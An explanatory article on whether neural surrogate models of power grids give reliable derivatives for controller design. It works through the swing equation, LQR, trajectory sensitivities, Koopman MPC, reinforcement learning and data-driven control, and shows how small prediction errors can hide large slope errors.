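# Can neural surrogate models be trusted for designing power grid controllers? The reliability of learned sensitivities

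## What is a neural surrogate of a power grid, and why does a controller need its derivatives?

A neural surrogate of a power grid is a neural network that replaces a slower, unknown or proprietary model of generators, inverters or a whole grid. Engineers train it on recorded or simulated behaviour until its predictions match that behaviour. One use is designing controllers, which adjust a power plant's output when voltage or frequency strays from its target. Many design methods work directly with the surrogate's derivatives rather than its predictions. These derivatives measure how much the predicted motion changes when the system's state or the control signal changes slightly. Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate derivatives, and most training and testing checks only the predictions.

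### Frequency, inertia and damping

An alternating-current grid runs at a nominal frequency, 60 Hz in the United States and 50 Hz in Europe. In a grid of conventional power plants, the frequency is set by the speed at which the generators turn, because electromagnetic forces hold all their rotors in step. While supply and demand balance, the speed stays constant. When a plant fails, the missing energy comes from the kinetic energy of the remaining rotors, which slow down. Power engineers call this stored energy the grid's inertia.

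*Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) describes a case with thirty 1,000-megawatt generators. When one fails, each of the other 29 has to supply about 34 extra megawatts from its rotor. Frequency drops from 60 Hz to about 59.7 Hz in the first second and, if nothing else responds, reaches 59.5 Hz after about two seconds. At that level, most US grids start to disconnect customers automatically. A generator's inertia constant is how long its stored energy alone could supply its rated power, typically 2 to 7 seconds.

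Engineers also measure each rotor's angle against a reference that turns at the grid's frequency. The power a generator delivers depends on this angle. A rotor that runs ahead delivers more power, which slows it, and one that falls behind delivers less and speeds up again. A disturbance therefore makes the rotor swing about its resting angle like a mass on a spring. Damping is anything that drains energy from the swing. Some of it comes from customers' motors, which draw less power at lower frequency (Denholm and colleagues give a 1–2% fall in demand for a 1% fall in frequency). Engineers can design controllers to add more.

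### Why engineers want surrogates

Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, power-electronic converters that produce an alternating voltage by fast switching. These inverter-based resources have no inherent inertia, but they can react to a change in frequency many times faster than a steam valve. In a 2023 article on simulation at the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), Guest, Commerford and colleagues write that physics governs the synchronous generators in older plants, while site-specific control software determines what an inverter does.

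Manufacturers usually keep that software secret. AEMO receives the controller models as obfuscated machine code, typically built from the same source code that runs on the inverters in the field. Cecati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Analysis in IBR-Dominated Grids*, conclude that intellectual-property protection makes detailed analytical models of inverter-dominated grids unavailable. Even when vendors share information, the documentation of firmware, protection logic and current limits is often incomplete, according to *A Unified Mamba–MoE Surrogate for Closed-Loop Simulation and Measurement-Window Forecasting* (2026). Kwon, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Learning of Proprietary Inverter Models for Grid Dynamic Studies*, list the tuning of control gains among the tasks that this secrecy obstructs. Engineers can't differentiate obfuscated machine code on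 paper, so to get a derivative they have to change an input slightly, run the simulation again and compare the results.

Those runs are slow because electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation follows the waveforms of voltage and current in steps of microseconds (25 microseconds in AEMO's large model). Coarser tools track only the magnitude and phase of the waveforms and run much faster, but they can miss problems with power electronics. In one AEMO investigation, a coarse simulation showed a high-voltage direct-current link staying connected through an event that had actually tripped it, while EMT simulation reproduced the trip. EMT simulation later revealed sustained oscillations among the inverters of the West Murray Zone that the coarse tools could not reproduce. AEMO and the manufacturers then used the EMT model to retune the controllers.

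EMT simulations have become faster. A 30-second simulation took AEMO more than 24 hours in 2016 and under an hour and a half by mid-2022, for a model of the whole mainland system with more than 130 inverter-based sites. The Energy Networks Association reports that a British project cut the run time for a simulation of the same length, covering England and Wales, from several hours to about 20 minutes. Zhao, Ploof and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid EMT-TS Simulation of High-IBR Penetration Power System*, achieve run times of 15 to 20 minutes at the grid operator ISO New England, but only by confining the EMT detail to one area. They still call a complete EMT model of an operator's grid unrealistic.

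Qu, Tao and colleagues (2026) claim in *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for EMT-Level Surrogate Modeling of Grid-Forming Inverters* that EMT tools typically handle dozens of devices at most. Given these figures, that looks too pessimistic for models with one block per site, though Qu and colleagues are considering a harder case, storage stations with over a thousand separate inverters. Even 20 minutes per run is slow for design work, because a thousand runs in sequence take about two weeks.

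*Acceleration of Power System Dynamic Simulations using a Deep Equilibrium Layer* (Bossart, Lara and colleagues, 2024) replaced part of a synthetic 36-bus grid with a neural model, which cut the number of states from 432 to 14 and the average simulation time from 5.86 seconds to 1.23. But a conventional simplified model with 31 states was almost as fast, at 1.28 seconds, and about as accurate. The neural model's advantage was that building it required no knowledge of the devices in the part it replaced. Neural surrogates therefore seem more useful for modeling equipment whose details are secret than for speeding up simulations.

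### One generator and a large grid

The smallest model that shows rotor swings is the single-machine infinite-bus system: one generator, connected to a grid so large that nothing the generator does can alter the grid's voltage or frequency. AEMO also uses this arrangement as a test bench for vendors' inverter models. The motion of the generator follows the swing equation,

M δ'' + D δ' + (E V / X) sin δ = P_m

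Here δ is the rotor angle in radians, and each prime marks one time derivative. M is the inertia and D is the damping coefficient. E is the generator's internal voltage, V is the voltage of the large grid, and X is the reactance between them (the alternating-current counterpart of resistance). P_m is the mechanical power from the turbine. The sine term is the electrical power the generator delivers, and it acts as the spring.

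*Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (Kang, Kim and Yun, 2026) compares learned models on this system. One of its settings is a convenient example: E = V = 1, X = 2, D = 0.1, M = 0.2 and P_m = 0.3. If these are the usual per-unit values (fractions of a rated quantity), M = 0.2 corresponds to an inertia constant of about 38 seconds on a 60 Hz grid. Such a machine is much heavier and slower to respond than a typical power plant, but the algebra is the same.

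Control theory works with first-order equations, so let ω = δ' be the rotor's speed relative to the grid. The swing equation becomes

δ' = ω

ω' = (P_m − (E V / X) sin δ − D ω) / M

With the state x = (δ, ω) and the input u = P_m, this has the general form x' = f(x, u). The function f, called the vector field, gives the rate of change of the state at every point.

At an equilibrium both rates are zero. That requires ω* = 0 and sin δ* = P_m X / (E V) = 0.6, so δ* = 0.6435 radians, or about 37 degrees. For small deviations Δx and Δu from this point, a first-order Taylor expansion of f gives

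Δx' = A Δx + B Δu

The matrix A holds the partial derivatives of f with respect to the state, and B those with respect to the input. The top component of f is just ω, so its derivatives with respect to δ, ω and u are 0, 1 and 0. Differentiating the bottom component gives −(E V / M X) cos δ*, −D/M and 1/M. With a semicolon between rows, the example yields

A = [0, 1; −2, −0.5]

B = [0; 5]

With the input held fixed, a deviation of the form v e^(λt), where v is a constant vector, solves the linear equation when λ is an eigenvalue of A. The eigenvalues are the roots of

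λ² + (D/M) λ + (E V / M X) cos δ* = 0

which here reads λ² + 0.5 λ + 2 = 0 and gives λ = −0.25 ± 1.39i. The real part is the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part is the frequency of the swing, in this case one swing every 4.5 seconds. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, small disturbances die out. A single positive real part is enough to make them grow. The example has an equilibrium of that kind as well, at δ = π − 0.6435, where the sine is again 0.6 but the cosine is negative. The −2 in A turns into +2, the eigenvalues become 1.19 and −1.69, and the slightest push sends the rotor away.

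The damping ratio ζ condenses this into one number. The textbook damped oscillator, which Al-Janahi, Ko and Zhu (2025), in *TRASE-NODEs*, use as a test case, has the equation

x'' + 2 ζ ω_n x' + ω_n² x = u

where ω_n is the natural frequency. Matching coefficients with the generator gives ω_n = √2 and ζ = 0.5 / (2√2), or about 0.18. It is also possible to read ζ straight off a complex eigenvalue, as minus its real part divided by its absolute value. At 0.18, each swing is roughly a third the size of the one before. At zero the oscillation never stops, below zero it grows, and from 1 upwards there is no oscillation at all.

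### From A and B to a feedback gain

A feedback controller measures the state and sets the input accordingly. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) does so with constant gains, Δu = −K Δx. The designer chooses a matrix Q that prices deviations of the state and a matrix R that prices control effort. The LQR gain K is the one that minimises the total cost

C = ∫ (Δxᵀ Q Δx + Δuᵀ R Δu) dt

from the present to infinity. The solution is K = R⁻¹ Bᵀ P, where P is the symmetric positive solution of the algebraic Riccati equation

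Aᵀ P + P A − P B R⁻¹ Bᵀ P + Q = 0

With two states, this can be done by hand. Kang and colleagues set R = 0.1 and give Q the diagonal entries 10 and 1, so a deviation in angle is penalized ten times as heavily as one in speed. Let p and q be the top-right and bottom-right entries of P. The top-left entry of the Riccati equation is then 250 p² + 4 p − 10 = 0, which gives p = 0.1922. The bottom-right entry is 250 q² + q − 1 − 2p = 0, which gives q = 0.0724. Since R⁻¹ Bᵀ = (0, 50), the gain is K = 50 (p, q) = (9.608, 3.622), which matches their published value.

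Substituting the feedback into the linear equation gives the closed loop, Δx' = (A − B K) Δx. Its eigenvalues, −3.26 and −15.35, are both real, so the slow swing is gone. A deviation nearly vanishes in a little over a second.

The calculation of K uses only A, B, Q and R. Q and R encode the designer's preferences, so K depends on the physical system only through A and B. If A and B come from a surrogate, their errors carry over into K, and accurate trajectory forecasts don't correct them because the calculation doesn't use forecasts. Treating the fitted model as exactly true in this way is called certainty-equivalent design. The stability of the real system depends on a matrix that combines the generator's true A and B with the K computed from the learned ones. If the learned and true values differ enough, an eigenvalue of that matrix can have a positive real part, which makes the system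 unstable.

A and B are also valid at only one operating point. If the turbine's power rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the resting angle grows, its cosine falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the −2 in A becomes −1.5. A surrogate used to design a controller for a range of conditions therefore needs correct derivatives across that range.

### Derivatives along a whole trajectory

A large disturbance carries the system far from any equilibrium. Some design methods also optimise over an entire future motion; model predictive control, which repeatedly plans future inputs and applies the first of them, is the main example. For these the relevant derivative is the trajectory sensitivity s(t) = ∂x(t)/∂u, the change in the state at each later time per unit change in the input. Differentiating both sides of x' = f(x, u) with respect to u, with the chain rule, gives a differential equation for it:

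s' = (∂f/∂x) s + ∂f/∂u

If the initial state does not depend on u, s starts at zero. *Ranking the Parameters Shaping Grid Dynamics* (2026) treats this as the standard formulation for power systems. The same construction works for a change in a physical parameter. For a change in the starting state, s starts at 1 and the last term drops out. The Jacobians in the equation are the ones that gave A and B, but here they are evaluated along the trajectory and so vary with time, as *Quantifying Bounds of Model Gap for Synchronous Generators* (2021) notes.

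Suppose the example generator sits at its equilibrium and the mechanical power steps up very slightly. The equation then reduces to s' = A s + B. The sensitivity of the angle rises to about 3.9 after 2.3 seconds, swings back, and settles at 2.5. An extra 0.01 of mechanical power therefore moves the angle by about 0.039 radians at the peak of the first swing and by about 0.025 radians once it settles.

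A cruder way to get the same quantity is to run a trusted simulator twice with inputs that differ by a small ε, subtract the results and divide by ε. *A Unified Approach for Learning the Dynamics of Power System Generators* (2024) describes this method for the sensitivity of frequency to a power set-point. Fisher and Hiskens (2025), in *Determining Disturbance Recovery Conditions by Inverse Sensitivity Minimization*, instead use the differential equation, because a solver can compute the sensitivities with little extra computation while it integrates the states. They also show that in a single-machine infinite-bus system recovering from a fault, the sensitivity of frequency to mechanical power grows without limit as the power approaches the value at which the generator no longer recovers. The derivative is presumably hardest to learn near this value, where the grid is closest to failure.

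### Three kinds of learned model

A **neural ODE** (ordinary differential equation) puts a network f̂(x, u; θ), with adjustable weights θ, in the place of the vector field. A numerical solver integrates it, as it would any other differential equation. In the version of Kang and colleagues, training picks n short segments of known trajectories, predicts m steps x̂ from the start of each, and minimises the mean squared error

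L = (1 / n m) Σ ‖x̂ − x‖²

Since the state and the input are both arguments of the network, automatic differentiation (the software that computes the gradients for training) can compute ∂f̂/∂x and ∂f̂/∂u at any point. These are the learned A and B, and substituting them into the equation for s gives learned trajectory sensitivities. The learned A and B are exact derivatives of the network, but they are not guaranteed to be close to the derivatives of the generator, because L contains no term for them.

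The usual training procedure uses the network's Jacobian, ∂f̂/∂x, but never compares it with the true Jacobian. This procedure, the adjoint method, is described by Al-Janahi and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the loss by integrating a second equation backwards in time, and the network's Jacobian is the coefficient in that equation. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feasibility Study of Neural ODE and DAE Modules* that the resulting gradients have the same form as trajectory sensitivities in power engineering.

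A surrogate of real equipment may also have states with no assigned physical meaning. This is true of 12 of the 14 states in the model of Bossart and colleagues; the other two represent the measured current. An engineer therefore cannot check the model's Jacobian entry by entry against a physical A, but can still compare quantities that do not depend on the choice of internal states, such as the eigenvalues of the main oscillations or the response of current to voltage.

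A **differentiable physics model** keeps the known equations and learns only what is missing from them. For the example system, Kang and colleagues keep the swing equation and train two numbers, M and D, by gradient descent through the solver on the same loss L. The formulas above then give A and B. The 0 and 1 in the top row of A are exact by construction, so errors in M and D can affect only the bottom row of A and the entry 1/M in B. This approach requires knowing the equation, and if the equation omits a control loop in the real plant, the derivatives omit it too. For inverters with undisclosed controls, Kwon and colleagues combine a generic set of inverter equations with a neural ODE that learns the remainder.

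A **physics-informed neural network (PINN)** usually represents the solution itself. Its input is the time t and its output is the state x̂(t; θ), so no solver is necessary. Kang and colleagues minimise

L = mean ‖dx̂/dt − f(x̂)‖² + λ_d mean ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ_i ‖x̂(0) − x(0)‖²

The first term penalises violations of the known equation at many sampled times, the second penalises misfit to data, and the third penalises error in the curve's starting point. The factors λ_d and λ_i set the relative weights of the terms.

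Such a network provides neither A nor B because its only input is t. A describes how f changes when the state moves off the trajectory at a given moment, and B describes how f changes when the system's input changes. The only derivative available from the network is dx̂/dt, the velocity along one solution for one system input. Differentiating again does not help much. It gives x'' = (∂f/∂x) x', which at any instant supplies two equations for the four entries of A, and none for B because the system's input never varied. At the equilibrium, where LQR needs the matrices, x' is zero and those two equations no longer constrain A. Kang and colleagues left PINNs out of their control experiment for this reason.

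There are two ways around this obstacle. The first uses the PINN to estimate M and D during training, which Kang and colleagues also do. The swing equation then gives A and B, so they come from the formula and not from the network's derivatives. The second is to give the network the initial state and the control input as extra arguments, so that differentiating its output gives trajectory sensitivities directly. The network must then learn a family of solutions instead of just one, and Kang and colleagues warn that this makes training significantly harder.

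## In what ways are learned models used to design grid controllers?

Engineers use learned models to design grid controllers in four main ways. They can linearise the model and compute a fixed feedback gain, run an optimiser on the model while the grid operates, adjust a controller's parameters by gradient descent, or train a controller by trial and error (reinforcement learning). These methods differ in which derivatives they take from the model. Other methods compute control inputs from recorded data without fitting a model of the usual kind.

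### Computing a fixed gain

The LQR calculation for the example generator uses the simplest approach, taking only A and B from the model at one operating point. Kang and colleagues repeated that calculation with the Jacobians of a neural ODE.

Engineers can also estimate a larger grid's linear model directly from measurements, without a neural network. Guo, Zenelis and colleagues (2021) do this in *WAMS-Based Model-Free Wide-Area Damping Control by Voltage Source Converters* to suppress oscillations between distant groups of generators. Their data come from phasor measurement units, sensors that record voltages and currents across the grid against a common clock. Converters then damp several oscillations at once, without the correction for one disturbing the others. In simulations of a modified IEEE 68-bus system (a standard test grid with 68 nodes, or buses), the method worked under different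 operating conditions and network layouts.

Guo and colleagues call their method model-free because it needs no physical parameters or network map. It still depends on an estimate of the system's dynamics, so an error in the estimate carries over to the controller. Its main advantage over computing a gain once is that it can update the control signals as conditions change.

### Planning with a learned predictor

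Model predictive control (MPC) plans the inputs for the next N steps, applies the first and plans again from the newly measured state. It therefore needs trajectory sensitivities over the whole horizon. The model computes each step from the one before, so errors in these sensitivities can accumulate.

If the predictor is a neural network, the optimisation problem can have many local minima and take too long to solve for real-time use. Koopman models avoid this by lifting the nonlinear system, which means describing it with more coordinates than it has states, chosen so that the motion is nearly linear in them. For the example generator, one choice is z = (cos δ, sin δ, ω). The equation for ω' is exactly linear in these coordinates, because its only nonlinear term, sin δ, is now one of them. But sin δ itself changes at the rate ω cos δ, which is a product of two coordinates, and adding that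 product as a fourth coordinate only produces further products. In practice, engineers therefore use a limited number of coordinates and fit the best linear approximation.

Korda, Susuki and Mezić (2018), in *Power grid transient stabilization using Koopman model predictive control*, used these same three coordinates for every generator in a chain of seven New England test grids. They simulated 10,000 trajectories of 2.5 seconds with random inputs and sampled them every 50 milliseconds. A least-squares fit then gave the matrices of the predictor

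z(k+1) = A z(k) + B u(k)

Here A and B describe one 50-millisecond step of the lifted state, unlike the continuous-time Jacobians of the generator. In the test, a short circuit in the first grid led to the loss of a line 0.13 seconds later. Without control, the disturbance destabilised the whole chain. Controllers in each grid, one per grid, kept the frequency deviation within about 0.2 Hz by planning one second ahead and adjusting the generators' mechanical power by up to 20%. Computing each control action took about 10 milliseconds on a laptop. When Korda and colleagues controlled only the first grid, the chain stayed stable, but oscillations in the other six lasted much longer.

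They tested the controller on the nonlinear swing equations, not on the fitted predictor. All the training data came from the grid before the fault, but the controller had to work on a network that had lost a line. Both points count in the method's favour, but the simulated turbines could change their power by 20% instantly, which no steam turbine can do, and the grids contained no inverters.

A linear predictor also has the same derivatives with respect to the input at every starting point. One unit of input always changes the lifted state k steps later by A^(k−1) B, whereas the real response depends on where the system starts. After a small push, the example generator swings with a period of 4.5 seconds at a turbine power of 0.3 and 5.2 seconds at 0.4, but the predictor must use the same response for both. The difference is small over a one-second horizon, and fresh measurements every 50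 milliseconds correct much of the remaining error. The difference would matter more for a controller that plans over several swings.

Korda and colleagues chose their coordinates from the known form of the swing equation, but equipment with secret controls has no known equation to guide the choice. In *Data-Driven Linear Koopman Embedding for Networked Systems*, Hossain, Adesunkanmi and Kumar (2022) use a neural network to jointly learn the lifting, the linear dynamics and the projection back to the original variables. They then use the learned model in MPC for emergency voltage control. *Robust deep Koopman model predictive load frequency control of interconnected power systems* similarly combines a learned Koopman model with MPC for load frequency control, which adjusts generation to match demand.

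### Tuning a controller by gradient descent

Engineers can fix the form of a controller in advance and tune its parameters on a surrogate, instead of solving an optimisation problem at every step. They simulate the controlled system, compute a loss J, differentiate J with respect to the parameters ρ and move ρ in the direction that lowers J.

*Neural ODE-Based Frequency Stability Assessment and Control of Energy Storage Systems* (2025) does this for a storage unit connected to an infinite bus. The unit's software imitates a synchronous generator, so its states are again an angle and a speed. One neural network f̂ represents the vector field, and a second, smaller one is the controller u = π(x; ρ). With s = ∂x/∂ρ, the chain rule gives

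s' = (∂f̂/∂x + ∂f̂/∂u · ∂π/∂x) s + ∂f̂/∂u · ∂π/∂ρ

The study computes the resulting gradient with the adjoint method, which gives the same answer with less computation. Both learned Jacobians appear in the equation, so errors in either change the direction in which the optimiser adjusts the controller.

Training alternates between the two networks. In each round, the current controller runs on a simulator for 100 two-second episodes. The resulting data are used to update the surrogate, and gradients through the surrogate are then used to update the controller. Both updates must be repeated because a new controller drives the system into states that were rare in the earlier data. After two rounds, the controller reduced the frequency deviation by 53% in ANDES, an open-source power system simulator. It also gave smaller deviations than an MPC baseline after a sudden increase in load. The test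 was fair because the simulator served as the reference model, but the system was easy. It had two states and a known equation, and tuning the controller on that equation would have been simpler.

*Koopman-based Differentiable Predictive Control for the Dynamics-Aware Economic Dispatch Problem* (2022) differentiates through a learned Koopman model to train a policy for economic dispatch (deciding how much each generator should produce). It then simulates the policy with both the Koopman model and the swing equations, and compares the generators' frequencies. This comparison takes little compute and can reveal that a policy works only on the surrogate.

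A more ambitious project at Imperial College London searches for a design that performs well in the worst case. Ochoa, Chaudhuri and O’Malley, in *Optimal Control for Robust Dynamic Performance in Inverter-Dominated Power Systems*, write the problem as

min over designs, max over scenarios, of Ψ = ∫ ψ dt

A design consists of the structure and parameter values of the inverters' controls. A scenario consists of a large disturbance, the grid's initial state, and the power set-points before and after the disturbance. Ψ is the total dynamic error over the event.

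In the completed version, the optimiser uses explicit equations for the grid and alternates between two phases. One phase holds the design fixed and looks for the scenario that makes Ψ largest. The other improves the design against all the bad scenarios found so far. Because the equations are approximate, the optimiser tests the candidates from each phase in EMT simulations and uses the results to choose which to keep. On the IEEE 9-bus system, this gave better worst-case performance than conventional design and captured what happens when inverters reach their current limits. But the explicit equations become impractical for large systems, and manufacturers may not disclose them.

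Ochoa and colleagues therefore propose a neural version, which they describe as still in progress. A network learns from EMT simulations to predict Ψ directly from the design and the scenario. Gradient descent on the network's output then improves the design, while gradient ascent searches for worse scenarios. Decoders turn any vector the search produces into a permissible design or scenario. EMT simulations check the network's accuracy and supply data for retraining.

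This method uses neither A nor B. The derivative it needs is that of Ψ with respect to a control parameter K, which equals

dΨ/dK = ∂Ψ/∂K + ∫ (∂ψ/∂x) (∂x/∂K) dt

where ∂Ψ/∂K is the direct effect of K on the cost, if there is one. The integral condenses a trajectory sensitivity into a single number. That is less to learn than a full model of the dynamics, but it also leaves an engineer with no Jacobian to inspect. EMT checks can reject a design that looks good only to the network. They are less effective against a missed scenario, because if the network wrongly predicts that a disturbance is harmless, the search has no reason to simulate it.

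This kind of tuning can also be done without gradients. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the measured performance of a few trial runs and uses it to choose the next parameters to try. This method suits controllers with few parameters, while the Imperial search covers many designs and scenarios together.

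### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses actions, a simulator or a real system responds, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase a numerical reward. Training takes a very large number of trials, and a fast surrogate can simulate most of them.

In *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hossain, Yin and colleagues (2022) trained an emergency control policy on the IEEE 300-bus system. After a short circuit, stalled air-conditioner motors can hold the voltage down for several seconds. The policy has to disconnect just enough customers to restore the voltage, and it makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. A neural network learned how 142 bus voltages and 34 controllable loads change from one decision to the next.

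Their search algorithm adjusts the policy without differentiating this network. It picks 60 random directions in which to perturb the policy's weights, simulates the policy with each perturbation added and then subtracted, and shifts the weights according to the difference in reward along the 30 best directions. Hossain and colleagues prefer this to gradient methods partly because the grid and the reward are not smooth. The difference in reward still estimates a slope, though, and both rewards come from the surrogate. If the surrogate predicts the wrong voltage rise from a disconnection, the search moves in a wrong direction too. Large perturbations average out small fluctuations in the surrogate's output, but they can't remove an error that persists over the whole range.

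Training took about 800 seconds, compared with 6,500 for the same algorithm on a physics-based simulator. The number of samples needed from that simulator fell from 600,000 to 15,000. Some of these reductions probably come from a better starting point, because the new policy began by imitating an existing rule for disconnecting load. In tests on 132 combinations of fault location and operating condition, its average reward was −3,859.60, less than 1% worse than the −3,828.91 for the policy trained entirely on the simulator.

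Hossain and colleagues had to smooth the original reward because it had a jump near the required voltage, which disrupted training on the surrogate but not on the simulator. They also retrained the surrogate regularly on data from the current policy, because performance dropped drastically when the policy led the surrogate into states it had not been trained on. *Power system frequency monitoring and emergency control with neural ordinary differential equations* instead trains a neural ODE in near real time on the disturbance under way. This removes the need to anticipate every disturbance, but it leaves little time to check the model.

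*Power System Frequency Dynamics Modeling, State Estimation, and Control* (2024), from a group at South Dakota State University, uses a neural ODE to estimate the states of the grid's frequency dynamics and a separate reinforcement learning policy to provide fast frequency support. The policy is trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the reward that will follow. The trained policy outperformed MPC and needed less computation per step.

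The policy in this comparison is model-free, so its training does not use derivatives of the neural ODE. However, soft actor-critic updates the policy using the derivative of the critic with respect to the action. The critic is also learned, so its derivatives can be wrong for the same reasons as a surrogate's.

The group has also sped up training without replacing the simulator. Aslami, Aryal and colleagues (2024) connected the algorithm to an Opal-RT machine, specialised hardware that simulates power systems in real time, and cut training time by a factor of about 17. Surrogates have to compete with such improvements, and their accuracy varies. *Active Learning of Microgrid Frequency Dynamics Using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* reports a goodness of fit between 60% and 99%, depending on the state variable, for a model of the microgrid in Cordova, Alaska. The mean squared error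 was in the range of 10⁻⁶ per unit, which for frequency on a 60 Hz grid would correspond to a typical error of about 0.06 Hz.

### Controlling directly from recorded data

Direct data-driven predictive control keeps the repeated optimisation of MPC but replaces the fitted model with a table of past measurements. The best-known version, data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), rests on a theorem about linear systems by Willems and colleagues. As *A Data-Driven Optimal Control Architecture for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains, the theorem applies to a recording of the system's inputs and outputs, cut into overlapping windows of equal length. If the inputs varied enough during the recording, every input-output sequence of that length that the system can produce is a weighted sum of the windows.

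Each window has a past part (U_p, Y_p) and a future part (U_f, Y_f). The controller looks for weights g that satisfy

[U_p; Y_p; U_f; Y_f] g = [u_ini; y_ini; u; y]

where u_ini and y_ini are the latest measurements. The future inputs u and outputs y that satisfy this equation are the ones the system can actually produce, and the optimiser picks the best of them. For m inputs, n states, T_ini past samples and N future ones, the recording must contain at least (m + 1)(T_ini + N + n) − 1 samples. The example generator, linearised, has one input and two states. With three past samples and ten future ones, 29 samples are enough if there is no noise.

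No derivative appears in this procedure, but the recorded windows still determine how the outputs respond to the inputs. A variant called transient predictive control makes this explicit. Graf, Moffat and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware*, compress the recording in advance into a predictor

ŷ = H_p z_p + H_u u

where z_p holds recent measurements. H_u is a matrix of sensitivities, one for each pair of future output and future input. Unlike the derivatives of a neural network, these numbers are the fitted coefficients themselves. When the inputs in the data vary enough, a large error in H_u also causes large prediction errors, so an ordinary accuracy test can detect it. The price is linearity. H_u is valid near the conditions of the recording, and the controller needs new data when they change.

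Skipping the model improves performance only modestly where researchers have compared the two approaches. *Decentralized Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Power System Oscillation Damping* (2019) compared DeePC with MPC on a linear model fitted to the same data. Both eliminated the oscillations between regions, and DeePC damped them slightly better. *Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2019) found that longer recordings make DeePC more robust but slower, and it recommends the fitted model for large systems.

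*Data-Driven Koopman Predictive Control for Frequency Regulation of Power Systems* (Rezaei, Wang and Geng, 2026) extends the idea to nonlinear systems by computing 40 additional coordinates from the measurements before building the table. The researchers simulated the IEEE 39-bus system with inverters in place of its ten generators and recorded 1,000 steps with random inputs. The controller, which plans 0.1 seconds ahead, brought the frequency back to its nominal value with negligible overshoot. They treat the inverters as black boxes, but the simulated inverters follow a few known equations and have no inner control loops. The test therefore leaves out much of what makes real proprietary inverters difficult, such as current limits and protection logic.

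### From simulation to operating grids

Direct data-driven control has advanced furthest in hardware tests. In *Quadratic Regularization of Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2020), a laboratory converter injected white noise to collect data, then followed a step in power from 0 to 0.3 per unit with a rise time of 0.02 seconds. Leng and colleagues later replaced some or all of a converter's standard control loops and tested the result with hardware in the loop, where physical equipment is connected to a real-time simulation of the rest of the system. They point out that oscillations appeared in many wind farms after connection, even though manufacturers had thoroughly tested the turbines on an ideal voltage source. The infinite bus simplifies the generator example but represents a weak grid poorly.

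Graf and colleagues went further by connecting to a public grid. They first ran their controller on a microcontroller that costs about $10. Using a 500-point recording, it solved each optimisation in 3 milliseconds, within the 10 available. DeePC did not fit into the chip's memory with the same recording, and took 100 milliseconds even with 50 points. The controller also kept a small inverter's current below a set limit.

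Graf and colleagues then tested the controller on a 25 kVA inverter connected to the Munich distribution grid. Active power followed a step from 0 to 0.8 per unit without overshoot, while reactive power (the part that oscillates between source and load and helps support the voltage) stayed slightly below its target at low settings. They believe this was the first real-world demonstration of data-driven control on a grid-connected inverter. However, a 1,000-megawatt generator is about 40,000 times as large as the inverter, a conventional current controller still ran underneath the new one, and the experiment included no faults. They propose testing larger inverters, faults and unbalanced grids next.

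The Munich experiment did not use a neural network. The controllers built on neural surrogates have been tested only in simulation, often with simplified equations in place of the real equipment. A further obstacle for reinforcement learning is that model-free versions have no intrinsic guarantee of stability, according to Schoellig and colleagues. As of late 2026, neural surrogates are a research tool for grid control, not an established part of operating practice. They will probably enter practice first at the design stage, where engineers can use a surrogate to find candidate controller settings and then test them in the EMT simulations that operators such as AEMO already use for retuning.

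## Why can a model that predicts well have wrong derivatives?

Engineers test a surrogate's predictions at states and inputs for which they have data. A derivative also depends on what happens at neighbouring states and inputs, which the data may not cover. This section describes six ways a surrogate can pass such a test and still get the derivative wrong. More data of the same kind helps with some of them, but others require a different experiment or a change to the model or its training.

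### Small errors with steep slopes

Suppose a learned function differs from the true one by a ripple, ε sin(kx). The error in value never exceeds ε, but the ripple's slope is εk cos(kx), so the error in slope can reach εk. With ε = 0.001 and k = 200, the slope can be off by 0.2.

An error of this size can change the sign of a damping term. If the example generator has a fifth of its original damping, D = 0.02, the bottom-right entry of A is −D/M = −0.1. An extra 0.001 sin(200 ω) in the surrogate's formula for ω' adds 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 to that entry at the equilibrium, making it +0.1. The real part of the eigenvalues then moves from −0.05 to +0.05, so the surrogate's linear model has a growing oscillation, while the generator's oscillation dies out.

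Simulated trajectories would hardly show this. The ripple repeats every 0.03 radians per second of rotor speed, so a large swing crosses many cycles of it, and their effects nearly cancel. Only tiny swings grow, and they stop growing once the angle oscillates by about half a degree.

A limit on how sharply the error bends rules out such ripples. Let e = f̂ − f be the error. If |e| ≤ ε and |e''| ≤ M on the whole line, then

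|e'| ≤ √(2εM)

This is the simplest case of the Landau–Kolmogorov inequality. It follows from Taylor's theorem, which for any distance h gives

|e(x + h) − e(x − h) − 2h e'(x)| ≤ M h²

Both values of e are at most ε in absolute value, so |e'(x)| ≤ ε/h + Mh/2. This bound is smallest at h = √(2ε/M), where it equals √(2εM).

For the ripple, M = εk² = 40 and the bound is 0.28, which is above the actual slope error of 0.2. If M were at most 1, the same ε would limit the slope error to at most 0.045, and the damping entry would keep its sign. Because the bound depends on the square root of ε, cutting the value error by a factor of 100 tightens the slope bound only tenfold. With M = 1, guaranteeing slopes to within 0.01 requires values to within 0.00005.

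Practical surrogates often don't meet the conditions of the inequality. It requires the largest error at any point, while tests usually report an average over samples. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (Li, Yang and Zhang, 2026) states that accuracy in this averaged sense gives "essentially no control over derivatives". An inverter that reaches a hard current limit also has a kink in its vector field, where no finite M exists. Networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, x), have many kinks.

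Denser data help because samples closer together than a ripple's wavelength will reveal it. But taking two samples per ripple over a range of 1 requires 64 samples per variable, or about 260,000 to cover every combination of angle, speed and mechanical power. The noise also has to be small enough for a deviation of 0.001 to be detectable. Choosing a smoother model is usually easier than collecting such data.

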